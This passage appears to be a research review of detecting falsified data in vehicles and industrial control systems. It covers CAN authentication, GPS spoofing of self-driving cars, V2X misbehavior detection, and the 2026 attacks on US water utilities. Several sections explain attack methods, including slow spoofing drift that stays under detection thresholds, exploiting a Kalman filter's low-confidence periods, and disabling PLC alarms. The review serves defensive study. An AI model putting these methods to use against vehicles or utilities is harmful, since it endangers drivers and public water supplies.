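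The detector has not been tested against an adaptive attacker. The study assumes that the attacker cannot reproduce the joint patterns of genuine traffic, which is what an adaptive attacker would try to do. Ameen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with extreme values may overstate how well a detector handles plausible ones. The detector was also trained on the first 70% of each attack recording and tested on the rest, so it had already seen part of every attack in the test. Tailored false readings have weakened graph-based detectors in industrial sensor networks, and there is no obvious reason why a car would be safer.

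### Message authentication and stolen keys

A manufacturer can use message authentication instead of looking for signs of a false sender. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the data and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and discards the message if the codes differ. The data must also include a counter, or an attacker could replay an old message with its valid code.

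Authentication would stop a compromised radio without the right key from sending wheel speeds. The radio might still be able to silence the brake unit, but a simple timing detector would then register the missing wheel-speed messages. This makes the attack much easier to detect than a masquerade. Authentication can't prevent the loss of messages, however, or stop an attacker from flooding the bus.

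The main drawback of authentication codes is the space they take up. A four-byte code fills half of the eight data bytes in a full CAN message. Each guess by a forger has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it, compared with one in 256 for a one-byte code. Cho and Shin describe proposals to spread the code over several messages, hide it in the checksum fields or send it over a separate channel. Spreading the code delays verification. If it is divided among four messages sent 20 milliseconds apart, the receiver has to wait 60 milliseconds after the first one before it can verify the data, and a car moving at 72 kilometers an hour travels 1.2 meters in that time. Authentication also adds traffic to the bus and needs computing power, which is limited in cheap control units. A newer version of the protocol, CAN FD, allows up to 64 bytes of data per message, which makes the space problem much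 smaller.

A compromised unit that holds valid keys is a harder problem. Cho and Shin point out that an attacker with full control of a unit can read its memory, including any keys stored there. What the attacker can then forge depends on how the manufacturer has distributed the keys, because anyone who can check a code with a shared key can also produce one. If the dashboard, the transmission and the brake unit all use the same key for wheel speeds, an attacker who takes over the dashboard can forge wheel-speed messages. Digital signatures avoid this because the key that checks a signature can't create one. However, common signatures are 64 bytes long and would fill eight ordinary CAN messages.

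Separate keys for each pair of units would limit the damage, although the sender would have to calculate a code for every receiver. Hardware that never releases its key would also help, since the attacker could not copy the key to another unit. But the attacker could still make the compromised unit authenticate its own false data.

Fingerprints and authentication can each catch some attacks that the other misses. If the dashboard sends wheel speeds with a valid authentication code, the voltage on the bus may show that the message didn't come from the brake unit. If the brake unit sends the false speeds, the message passes both checks, and the remaining evidence is in messages from other units, such as an engine speed that doesn't match the wheel speeds.

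## Fleet telematics: false positions and vehicle data

A telematics unit is a small onboard computer that collects speed, engine and brake data from a vehicle's CAN bus, adds a satellite position and sends everything to a server, usually over the cellular network. The dispatcher or insurer who uses the data normally has no other view of the vehicle, like an operator monitoring a remote pumping station.

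### From the vehicle to the server

*From Physical to Cyber* (2016) describes the plug-in units that some insurers give to drivers. The unit connects to the diagnostic port under the dashboard and exchanges messages with the vehicle's control units. It also contacts the insurer's data center regularly, in part to confirm that nobody has unplugged it. Drivers who rarely brake hard and avoid risky hours can save up to 50% on their insurance. The driver, who has unlimited access to the unit, may therefore gain from a false reading.

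What could expose a false reading depends on where someone falsified it.

| Place of falsification | What can be false | What may still be genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Position and satellite-based speed | Wheel speed, motion sensors and cameras |
| Telematics unit | Everything the unit reports | Data in the vehicle's other control units |
| Connection to the server | Everything that arrives | The unit's own stored records |

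In *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars*, Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025) found that a false base station could hijack the cellular connection of a Tesla Model 3 or Cybertruck, and that insecure fallback modes could degrade service without warning. An attacker who controls the connection can block the car's reports, but would also have to defeat any encryption between the car and the server to change them.

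### Truck logging devices

Since December 2017, US rules have required many heavy trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which records driving hours to enforce limits meant to reduce fatigue. Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily (2024), in *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security*, examined a common model. They found that an attacker within wireless range could send arbitrary messages onto the truck's CAN bus and replace the device's software. They tested the device on a bench and in a 2014 Kenworth research truck. On development boards similar to the device's hardware, they also showed that malicious software could spread from one unit to the next without human help.

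About 880 logging devices are registered, but many are rebranded copies. Jepson and colleagues estimate that only a few tens of distinct models are in use, so one flaw can affect many brands. Manufacturers self-certify their devices, and according to Colorado State University's *Researchers highlight potential cybersecurity threats to trucking industry, supply chain* (2024), no rule required them to include security precautions.

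The researchers informed the manufacturer and CISA under a 90-day disclosure process. They recommended that manufacturers turn off unused wireless connections, give each device its own strong password, accept only signed software and remove the function for sending arbitrary CAN messages. Fleets with older trucks can also install a filter between the device and the diagnostic port.

The filter protects the truck from a compromised device, but malicious software in the device could still send the server a false position, speed and distance that agree perfectly with each other. Signed software is more useful here because it makes the device harder to corrupt.

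### What detectors look for in fleet data

A fleet operator might want a detector to notice several problems. A truck that leaves its depot at an unusual hour may have been stolen, a telematics unit that repeatedly stops reporting may have been tampered with, and a slow change in engine readings may indicate a fault. An intrusion could look like any of these, or the data could look normal if they are falsified well enough.

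Published work on learned detectors for trip data is often about driving and maintenance. *Assessing Driving Risk Through Unsupervised Detection of Anomalies in Telematics Time Series* (2024) models a trip as a sequence of hidden driving states, each with its typical speeds and accelerations. It flags trips that fit the model badly, which might indicate an accident or a vehicle that needs inspection. A false trip assembled from records of ordinary driving would probably fit the model well, so it would probably not be flagged.

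A detector by van Wyk and colleagues comes closer to checking for false data. The review *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reports that it combines a neural network with a statistical filter and compares the vehicle's own speed reading with its satellite speed and acceleration. The data came from one vehicle on a single trip of 2,980 seconds (about 50 minutes).

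None of the studies in this section tests a learned detector on falsified data from a working fleet. Results from single vehicles don't easily carry over to fleets, because false alarms add up across vehicles. A car owner might accept one false alarm a month, but the same rate in a fleet of 1,000 trucks means about 33 a day.

Comparing position reports across a fleet seems worth testing as a way to tell a satellite signal problem from a faulty unit. If forty trucks near the same port all report a sudden jump in position, the cause is more likely to be the satellite signal there than forty faulty units.

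### A 60-meter gap and a slower drift

Civilian GPS was built without signal authentication, so a transmitter can imitate the satellites and make a receiver calculate a false position, which is called spoofing. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016.

A spoofed receiver leaves the wheel sensors untouched, so a detector can compare the two. Suppose a truck's wheel speed is 20 meters a second for 10 seconds, while its satellite positions are 260 meters apart on a straight road:

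distance from wheel speed = 20 × 10 = 200 meters

residual = 260 − 200 = 60 meters

Some difference is normal. If satellite errors can add 8 meters and tire wear can make the wheel speed wrong by 1%, which adds 2 meters over this window, the tolerance is 10 meters. The 60-meter gap exceeds that and sets off the alarm.

If the false position instead drifts from the true one by only half a meter a second, the gap grows by 5 meters in 10 seconds, and every 10-second check passes. As with the slowly falsified tank level, the error accumulates, reaching 300 meters after ten minutes. A longer window helps because the false drift accumulates while the satellite error doesn't. Over a minute, the gap grows by 30 meters, which exceeds the tolerance of 8 + 12 = 20 meters, so the detector raises an alarm.

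The wheel-speed error also accumulates, so lengthening the window helps only up to a point. In this example, no window catches a steady drift below 0.2 meters a second, though better calibration of the wheel sensors would lower that limit. An undetected drift of 0.15 meters a second would put the reported position 540 meters ahead after an hour.

Wheel speed also doesn't show direction, so a truck could drive down one street while reporting the same distance on another. A gyroscope registers turns, and a map shows whether the reported track follows a road. But Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir (2018), in *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, found that a traveler under surveillance could evade both checks. Their algorithms searched a road network for false routes whose turns and curves matched plausible ones, and identified destinations the traveler could reach without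 raising an alarm. In a city with a regular street grid, many routes are likely to produce similar gyroscope readings.

### When one false source takes over

A self-driving car needs to know its position to within centimeters. It usually combines satellite positions with motion sensors and lidar, a laser scanner whose measurements the car matches to a detailed map. Shen and colleagues tested the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system and found that the motion sensors and lidar usually prevented spoofed satellite signals from distorting the car's estimated position, but with serious exceptions.

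The software uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension,

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is that of the measurement's error. The less certain the prediction, the more weight the measurement gets. Filters like this commonly discard a measurement as an outlier if its squared distance from the prediction, divided by P + R, exceeds 3.84.

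Suppose the prediction is correct, satellite and lidar positions each have a typical error of 10 centimeters, and a spoofed satellite position is off by 50 centimeters. If the prediction's typical error is 3 centimeters, the test value is 0.25 / (0.0009 + 0.01), or about 23, and the filter discards the false position. If the typical error is 30 centimeters, the test value is 0.25 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 2.5. The filter then accepts the false position, gives it a weight of 0.9 and moves the estimate by 45 centimeters. The update also lowers the estimated error variance, P, from 0.09 to 0.009. When a correct lidar position arrives, its test value is 0.45² / (0.009 + 0.01), or about 11, so the filter discards it.

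Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect. It appeared when sensor noise and inaccurate lidar matching left the filter unsure of its position. Outside such periods, fusion worked fairly well. In their initial analysis, 71% of the most effective false inputs moved the estimate by less than 50 centimeters, while a shift of about 90 centimeters was needed to make the vehicle leave the road.

The researchers then used six recordings of real sensor data to test an attack that waits for a period of low confidence in the position estimate. Given two minutes and the best settings for each recording, the attack moved the estimate far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. With settings chosen from other recordings, the success rates were 84% for leaving the road and 81% for entering the oncoming lane, compared with 4% and 0.2%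 for random false positions. In a simulator running the complete Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another.

These results cover one commercial-grade system, and the researchers did not spoof a real self-driving car. They assumed that the attacker could follow the car and track its position very precisely. Other manufacturers' software was not public, so its vulnerability is unknown. In a statement in Synced (2021), the researchers said they had contacted 29 companies before publication, of which 17 had started investigating and one was working on a fix.

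### Cameras as a second opinion

The researchers considered authenticated satellite signals, but these would require changes to satellites and receivers and could still be replayed. More accurate lidar matching would shorten the periods of low confidence, but the researchers saw no quick way to achieve it. As a short-term measure, they proposed using a camera to check the car's position in its lane.

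Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built a check that compares the fused position with the lane markings and stops the car in its lane if they disagree. On recorded sensor data, it caught every attack before the car touched the lane boundary and raised no false alarms. It also worked on a full-size test chassis. A check adapted from drones, based on predicted vehicle motion, did little better than guessing on the same problem, because half a meter matters on a road and cars are hard to model at speed or on curves.

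The camera check needs lane markings, but only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal where there were none, because the attacker can't choose when the filter's confidence drops. An attacker who knew about the check and tried to stay below its threshold could not push the car far enough to succeed. The study excluded attackers who deceive the camera and the satellite receiver at the same time.

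Stopping in a traffic lane can itself be dangerous. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, therefore used a camera and a detailed map to correct the vehicle's estimated position after detecting an attack. They tested the method in a simulator and on public recordings.

*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) showed another weakness in the fusion. The filter relies more on satellite positions when the car accelerates, and false positions have more effect at high speed. With simulated errors in the attacker's aim and timing, the new attack put the car off the road in 82% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for the 2020 attack, and into the oncoming lane in 73.5%, compared with 45.5%. The improvement may be partly due to the test conditions, since the 2020 study measured 84% and 74% for its own attack with tripled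 position errors but no reaction delay.

Zhang and colleagues also made a real vehicle hit the curb, at no more than 4 meters a second. For legal reasons, they did not transmit false satellite signals. As a defense, they suggest comparing the lidar and satellite positions directly. This seems sensible, because a take-over makes the filter discard the measurements that would expose it. They expect monitoring the filter's internal state to work less well against small, gradual changes.

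### Learned detectors of false positions

A learned detector can use the same comparison as the truck example while adapting to normal sensor errors. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, subtract the movement measured by onboard sensors from the movement between satellite positions. They divide the residual by its expected uncertainty and apply a cumulative-sum test:

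a(t) = max(0, ρ·a(t−1) + q(t))

Here a is the running total, q is the latest excess over the normal level, and ρ, which is at most 1, lets old evidence fade. A neural network combines the total with the current residual and its recent changes, and the detector confirms an alarm only after several suspicious time steps in a row.

Without the running total, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.12, the detector missed half of the spoofing events, and the average delay in detecting the rest rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds.

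The researchers trained the detector on part of one data set and applied it unchanged to two others from the same collection.

| Data | Recall | False alarm rate | Spoofing events caught | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the first set | 0.85 | 0.3% | All | 3.5 seconds |
| Second set | 0.95 | 1.3% | 3 of 4 | 19 seconds |
| Third set | 0.83 | 12.7% | 2 of 2 | 35 seconds |

The false alarm rate on the third set is far too high for everyday use. A conventional detector based on a Kalman filter caught the same two events with an average delay of 25.5 seconds and no false alarms. The third set has only 636 samples, too few to show which method is better, but the results give no reason to replace the simpler Kalman filter detector. The study also assumes that the attacker does not alter the onboard motion data, so it does not cover a compromised telematics unit.

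*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) adds a front camera. A model that processes images and text compares the maneuver shown by the camera and motion sensors with the one implied by the satellite positions. The researchers collected test data on public roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and altered the recorded positions to create false turns, frozen positions and slow drift while the car was stationary. The model runs only when speed, turning or acceleration suggests a new maneuver, which saves computing power. A slow drift on a long, straight highway might therefore rarely be checked.

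### False messages from other vehicles

Vehicles can also broadcast their position and speed by radio to help nearby vehicles avoid collisions. False data in these broadcasts come from outside the receiving vehicle, which has no access to the sender's wheel sensors. Sedar and Kalalas (2026) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* that an authenticated message can still contain false data. A detector can still check whether successive positions fit the reported speed, or whether two vehicles claim the same spot.

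Many studies use VeReMi, a family of simulated data sets with labeled false messages. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), which describes a framework for testing how vehicles respond to false messages, lists a 2026 successor called VeReMi NextGen. Simulation lets researchers label every message correctly, but the detectors' scores then depend on how realistic the simulated traffic and attacks are.

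Sedar and Kalalas compared two detectors on five kinds of false message. One was an LSTM network trained by reinforcement learning, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. With complete data, the LSTM network did better on all five. Its F1 score for positions shifted by a fixed amount was 0.98, compared with 0.72 for XGBoost. For delayed messages, the scores were 0.82 and 0.55.

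Real radio messages get lost, so the researchers also removed a fifth of the values at random. The network's score for senders that kept repeating one fixed position then fell from 0.98 to 0.58, about the same as the trees' 0.59. The network still scored higher than the trees on three of the other four kinds of false message.

They then tested an attacker who hides false data in these gaps. The attacker couldn't see inside the detector and knew only general statistics of normal messages. Both detectors had caught random false speeds almost perfectly, but in tests with such speeds, this attacker evaded the network in 58–78% of attempts and the trees in 0.3–35%. Even so, the network's accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.93.

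The ranking reversed when the attacker suppressed information in complete data. At the strongest setting, the network's F1 score fell from 1.00 to 0.93 and the trees' from 0.98 to 0.83. Running both detectors might cover some of these weaknesses, but Sedar and Kalalas did not test this. They propose adversarial training for the network as future work.

Vehicles could also train a shared detector through federated learning. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) explains how an attacker can poison this training even if every record has the correct label. False messages often overlap with genuine ones in the features the detector uses. An attacker can alter records within that overlap to change what the detector learns, and checking the labels would not reveal the poisoning.

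## The 2026 attacks on US water and energy controllers

The intruders who attacked US utilities in 2026 mostly used simpler methods than the attackers in the laboratory studies, who are already inside the system and try to evade a detector. They looked for PLCs that anyone could reach over the internet, some still protected only by a factory password, and changed the controllers' settings or programs. In some plants they also changed what the operators' screens showed and disabled alarms.

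### From March to December

An earlier, smaller campaign began in November 2023. A group called CyberAv3ngers, which the US government ties to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 controllers of one brand and replaced their programs with its own. The group typically left an anti-Israel message on the operator's screen, as it did at a waterworks in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania.

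On April 7, 2026, the FBI, CISA and other agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, which warned of a new campaign. Since at least March, intruders had disrupted PLCs at water, energy and local government organizations. They had copied the files containing the control programs and manipulated data on HMI and SCADA displays. Some victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

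In the July 22 update, the FBI, CISA and other agencies reported that the intruders were also altering and deleting control logic. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to the operators. The intruders had also begun targeting controllers from more manufacturers.

Four days later, a coordinated attack began on more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. According to ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency knew by July 30 of attacks in at least seven states, in which intruders had changed passwords and devices' network addresses. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, eSecurity Planet reported in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*.

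An advisory of August 19 described scripts for attacking PLCs that had been written with AI. On November 30, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), which traces the group's shift from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls at organizations in the US and the UK. The group had spent 18 months building up a set of rented servers with commercial engineering software, according to a summary in IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). In December, the security company Dragos reported a second wave of attacks, in July, that had gone almost unnoticed, according to NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026).

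### How firm the attributions are

The attribution of the campaign that began by March is fairly firm. The FBI, CISA and other agencies assess that an Iranian-affiliated group is responsible, though they have published little of their evidence. They describe the earlier CyberAv3ngers attacks as similar but do not say that the same people carried out both. Unit 42, however, identifies the group as CyberAv3ngers.

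It is less certain who carried out the Minnesota attack. The state's IT agency told Reuters that the timing, targets and method of access resembled earlier incidents, but it declined to name anyone (Vicens, *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'*, 2026). Several officials told reporters that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible (*U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The government had still not formally accused anyone by December, although NPR found that most experts suspected Iran.

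Dragos attributes the second July wave to a group it calls Struvite, which it does not connect to any country. It sees some technical overlap with CyberAv3ngers but no clear link. Dragos relies partly on material that a self-described hacktivist posted online, which it examined and judged genuine. The August advisory on AI-written scripts does not name a country or group.

### A missing alarm and a false reading

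Disabling an alarm is different from deceiving a detector. Suppose the water tank from the first section is 5 meters high. The PLC normally stops the pump at 4.00 meters and sounds an alarm if the level reaches 4.50. An intruder removes both functions from the control program but leaves the level reading alone. With the pump running, the level rises by 2 centimeters a minute, so the tank overflows 50 minutes after the water passes 4.00 meters, and no alarm sounds.

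The SCADA server receives the true level throughout. An operator watching the screen could see it climb to 4.20 and 4.40 meters, but in a small utility nobody may be watching, because the alarm is supposed to call the operator. A process-data detector would not depend on the deleted alarm. If its training data included no level above 4.00 meters and it tolerated 10 centimeters of error, it would raise its own alarm after five minutes, 20 minutes before the deleted alarm was due. A rule that the pump must be off above 4.00 meters would detect the problem even sooner.

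A mass balance is one of the better checks on a falsified level, but it would not detect a problem here. The inflow and the rising level are both real, so the residual is zero. The controller is behaving abnormally, and only a check that includes the control rules or the level's usual range can detect that.

To fool the detector as well, the intruder would have to send it a false level. The manipulated displays might have involved exactly that, but the advisory does not specify where on the path from sensor to screen the intruders changed the data. For the detector, this makes all the difference:

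| What the intruder changes | Level on the operator's screen | Level the detector receives | Would comparing the PLC's program with a trusted copy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the stop and the alarm from the PLC's program | True, but no alarm | True | Yes |
| Changes the value on the screen only | False | True | No |
| Makes the PLC's program report a false level | False | False | Yes |
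| Changes the PLC's network address | None, or the last one received | None, or the last one received | No, the program is unchanged |

The third row describes the position Stuxnet was in, and the concealment results from the water testbeds apply to it. In the last row, a disconnected tank may produce frozen values. Most of the detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer tested missed such values, but checking the age of each reading would catch them.

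A detector that monitors network traffic might have detected the intrusion before it affected the water. This would have been hard because the intruders connected with the manufacturers' own programming software, which IntelFusions notes could make their traffic look like authorized engineering work. However, the connections came from rented servers abroad, which is unusual for a town's maintenance contractor. A detector on the plant's network could still miss a connection made directly to a cellular modem at a remote tank.

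The July update describes a case that any detector relying on process data would have struggled to catch. At one US victim, the intruders loaded a program that kept the logic needed for ordinary operation but added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits. As long as the process stayed within those limits on its own, every reading would have been true and normal. A detector could have warned the operators only after the process left its safe range, but anyone who compared the program with the original could have found the added instructions on the first day.

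### How the victims noticed

A plant operator in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, noticed the problem when the water tower needed filling but the well was not running. "There was power — but there was no controls", the mayor told MPR News (*Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems*, 2026). The operator had in effect applied a control rule by eye, and a detector could apply the same kind of rule automatically. The cause was still unclear, and the town first announced that its plant was "offline for an unknown reason", StateScoop reported. With the well and the treatment plant shut down, Braham had only the water in its tower, according to Fortune (2026). Staff restored the supply within an hour and a half.

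In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the attack interrupted communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations (MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026)). The city disconnected the affected equipment and sent people to check the sites. The attack did not affect water levels or quality.

Elsewhere the losses were similar, with some exceptions:

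- Alpena Township in Michigan lost remote monitoring while its water and sewer service continued, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*.
- A well in Brown City, also in Michigan, produced no water for about two hours after attackers changed its network address, as Topping (2026) reports in *Cyberattack knocks water well offline in Brown City, Michigan*.
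- Clayton County, near Atlanta, found in the middle of the night that a pump station had failed and briefly told residents to boil their water, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*.
- Some utilities had pressure loss and flooding, according to CPO Magazine. There was no confirmed widespread contamination.

Somebody was bound to notice all of these failures. A locked-out operator knows within hours that something is wrong, even if they first suspect a broken modem. In the second wave, in July, the attackers quietly changed settings to push equipment toward its limits. NPR reports that operators could detect this only if they knew the old settings and happened to notice the new ones. Dragos found that the two waves together had reached thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries, and most of the second wave escaped public attention for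 four months.

When an attacker changes only the settings, the sensor readings remain accurate, so a detector that monitors process data has a fair chance of catching a large change. If the attacker raises the pump's stopping point from 4.00 to 4.80 meters, the level soon leaves its usual range. A change to 4.08 meters would stay within the 10-centimeter tolerance, and the detector would learn the new level as normal at its next retraining, as with poisoned data.

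No public account of the 2026 attacks mentions a victim using a machine-learning detector, so none shows one being deceived. Some victims may have had one, since most have published only a few sentences about their equipment. But their absence would fit the survey evidence that such detectors are rare, and small waterworks are among the least likely places to have one. McLaughlin describes a Pentagon-funded project with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents to defend water systems in real time, but that work is still at the research stage.

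The laboratory results and the field record therefore concern different steps of an attack. The experiments start with an intruder who already has access and test whether a detector can be fooled. In the field, the intruders gained access easily and seem to have met no detector that they needed to fool. The summer's attacks are not evidence that concealment works against neural networks, or that nobody will try it. Once a detector is installed, an attacker who already alters displays and alarms has a reason to falsify its data too.

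### Scripts written with AI

The August advisory from the NSA, CISA and other agencies, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), reports that attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses in this widely used family of controllers. The scripts were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change a controller's memory and program. The main targets were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

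The agencies think the attackers were probably exploring their targets and testing their tools in preparation for later disruption. They also believe AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to develop a working attack on industrial equipment. This seems plausible because the scripts relied on public information and existing software. It also weakens the earlier reassurance that an attacker would need unusual expertise to calculate false readings in a live plant, although the advisory doesn't report any script that did so.

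A script that only reads data does not change the process, so a detector that relies on process data cannot detect it. Traffic monitoring is better suited to this stage. The agencies recommend recording legitimate communication and raising an alert on any departure from it, such as a connection from an unfamiliar computer or a configuration change with no matching work order. An operator with a list of expected monitoring tools can more easily spot a script disguised as one.

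### What the recommended measures would have stopped

The FBI, CISA and other agencies' first recommendation is to disconnect controllers from the public internet. This would probably have stopped most of the year's attacks at the start, because the intruders were looking for exposed devices, and there were many. A Dragos manager told NPR, "Disrupting industrial equipment at scale now depends on exposure, not skill." Utilities that need remote access can put it behind a gateway that requires a second form of identification. The agencies also want utilities to secure their cellular modems.

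Disconnecting from the internet takes some work for a small utility, because its towers and wells may be miles apart and a contractor may rely on the connection to maintain them without knowing about the threat. Some operators avoid the problem by not using internet-connected technology. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept it out of his own system because securing it would cost too much. Disconnection also doesn't stop an intruder who uses stolen credentials to come in through the office network.

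Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to the program while it is in the "run" position. Someone has to turn it by hand at the cabinet, so an intruder abroad cannot. In the tank example, the switch would have kept the stop and the alarm in place. It would not have prevented the intruder from changing a value on the operator's screen, and it may not prevent changes to set points, which operators often need to adjust while the plant is running. Because the switch preserves whatever program is already loaded, even one an attacker has altered, the agencies tell operators to check the program before turning the switch to "run".

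The third measure, comparing the running program with a trusted copy, can detect the changes that matter most here, such as a deleted alarm, a disabled shutdown or an override of the safe limits, though it doesn't keep intruders out. The July update asks operators of one brand of controller to check reusable blocks of code closely, because the intruders had altered some of them. A change to such a block takes effect wherever the program uses the block, but the main program looks the same.

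If the comparison is made only once a year, a tank could go without its alarm for months, whereas an automatic nightly comparison would limit that to a day. The trusted copy also has to be genuine, and the agencies advise keeping backups offline and checking them for malicious logic before restoring one. The computer that makes the comparison could also be compromised. Stuxnet tampered with the engineers' own software to hide its changes to the PLC.

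Even a perfect comparison checks only the program. Neither the comparison nor the switch would help if a level reading were falsified between the sensor and the PLC.

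## Independent measurements and authenticated data as a check on telemetry

To catch a tank level reading falsified before it reaches the PLC, an operator needs another measurement that the intruder couldn't have changed. A technician can take one at the tank, but not continuously. Several research groups and vendors have therefore tried to automate these measurements with extra instruments that don't depend on the plant's controllers and network.

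### A probe on the controller's wires

*A Stealth Monitoring Mechanism for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graveto, Rosa and colleagues, 2018) presents the design of a small device called a Shadow Security Unit. It connects to the same wires as a PLC and measures the electrical signals arriving from the sensors and leaving for the pumps and valves. It also reads the PLC's network traffic, so a detector can compare what the PLC reports with the signals on its wires.

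Many industrial sensors transmit their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. If the level sensor in the tank example covers 0 to 5 meters, a level of h meters produces a current of

I = 4 + 16 × h / 5

At a true level of 4.50 meters, the wire carries 18.4 milliamperes. If an intruder has reprogrammed the PLC to report 2.00 meters, the current that matches the report is only 10.4 milliamperes. The probe detects this discrepancy without a model of the plant or any training data.

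Aircraft and nuclear plants use several controllers, sometimes of different designs, to guard against faulty ones, but Graveto and colleagues consider this too expensive for most industry. They also say that analyzing the archive is no substitute, because an attacker can feed the archive server false data or cut it off, and going through the server adds delay.

They name three incidents that a device like theirs could have detected earlier: Stuxnet, the BlackEnergy attack of December 2015, which cut power to at least 225,000 customers, and the sabotage of 150 sewage pumping stations in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. The argument is convincing for Stuxnet's pressure attack, because the real pressures on the PLC's input wires differed from the recorded ones sent to the control room. It is weaker for the power cut, because the attackers used stolen credentials and the operators' own HMIs, so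 the commands on the network would have matched the signals on the wires. The probe might still have noticed the malicious firmware that the attackers loaded beforehand, since it also monitors firmware upgrades.

Graveto and colleagues describe their validation as preliminary, so the case for the design depends mostly on reasoning of this kind. A probe also needs its own connection to the operator. If its measurements travel over the plant network, an intruder on that network may be able to alter them along with the PLC's measurements.

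### Raw signals on a separate network

Control Global's *IEEE paper on process sensor monitoring* describes a project at a large industrial facility in which engineers collected the raw sensor currents on a local network with no connection to the OT network and analyzed them there with machine learning. Malware on the plant network therefore couldn't reach the monitoring system.

The separate network is also useful when the main one fails. Control Global's *Sensor monitoring technology can make critical infrastructures less attractive targets for ransomware* (2021) describes a water facility where the OT system went down and the sensor monitoring kept working. A utility in that position can justify continuing to operate because it still knows its tank levels. Plymouth, Minnesota, which lost contact with two water towers in 2026, had to send people out instead. The Control Global account comes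 from an advocate of the technology, though, and a single outage is little evidence of how well the monitoring would detect falsified readings.

An attacker can falsify even a sensor's raw signal, before it is digitized. *Attacks on analog sensors in OT*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes an experiment in which researchers altered the output of the amplifiers that prepare some sensors' signals for digitizing. The resulting values were wrong but plausible, and the PLC would act on them. A network monitor can't detect this because the signal is already false when it becomes a message, and a probe connected after the amplifier would measure the same false signal. Detecting the attack requires another sensor with its own amplifier.

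### Three gauges, two sources

Suppose a tank has three level gauges. A and B are wired to the same PLC, while C has its own radio link to a separate display. The true level is 4.50 meters, but an intruder in the PLC makes both A and B read 2.00. A majority vote accepts 2.00 meters and discards the only true reading. An average gives 2.83 meters, which is also dangerously wrong.

An operator who counts data paths instead of gauges has one source for 2.00 meters and one for 4.50 meters. Since there is no majority, the operator has to treat the level as unknown and investigate further.

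The shared PLC makes a large difference to the risk. Assume that an intruder has a 1% chance of compromising each path in a given year and that these chances are independent. With three separate paths, the chance that a majority is false is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. With A and B on one PLC, it is 1%, the same as with a single gauge. The second gauge protects against a broken gauge but not against an intruder in the PLC. Separate paths also lose much of their value if the same stolen password opens all of them, and a detector that takes all three readings from the archive has only one source.

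Several published checks share a path with the data they are meant to verify:

- *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a chip whose tiny manufacturing differences make its responses practically impossible to copy. The chip is a good way to establish identity, but it obtains the sensor voltages from the PLC's own input register. A compromised PLC could supply false ones.
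- *SENAMI* combines listening to network traffic with active monitoring of selected devices. On a testbed, it detected 81–93% of attacks that tampered with values. However, a PLC that an intruder has reprogrammed could give the monitor the same false value that it gives the SCADA server.
- At a 2016 exercise on the SWaT testbed, one detector ran inside the six PLCs and another took its data from the archive. Attackers were allowed to alter values in transit or in the archive itself. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest on Industrial Control* (2018) notes that the archive's data may be compromised. The two detectors are more useful together, because a disagreement between them points to tampering somewhere between the PLCs and the archive.

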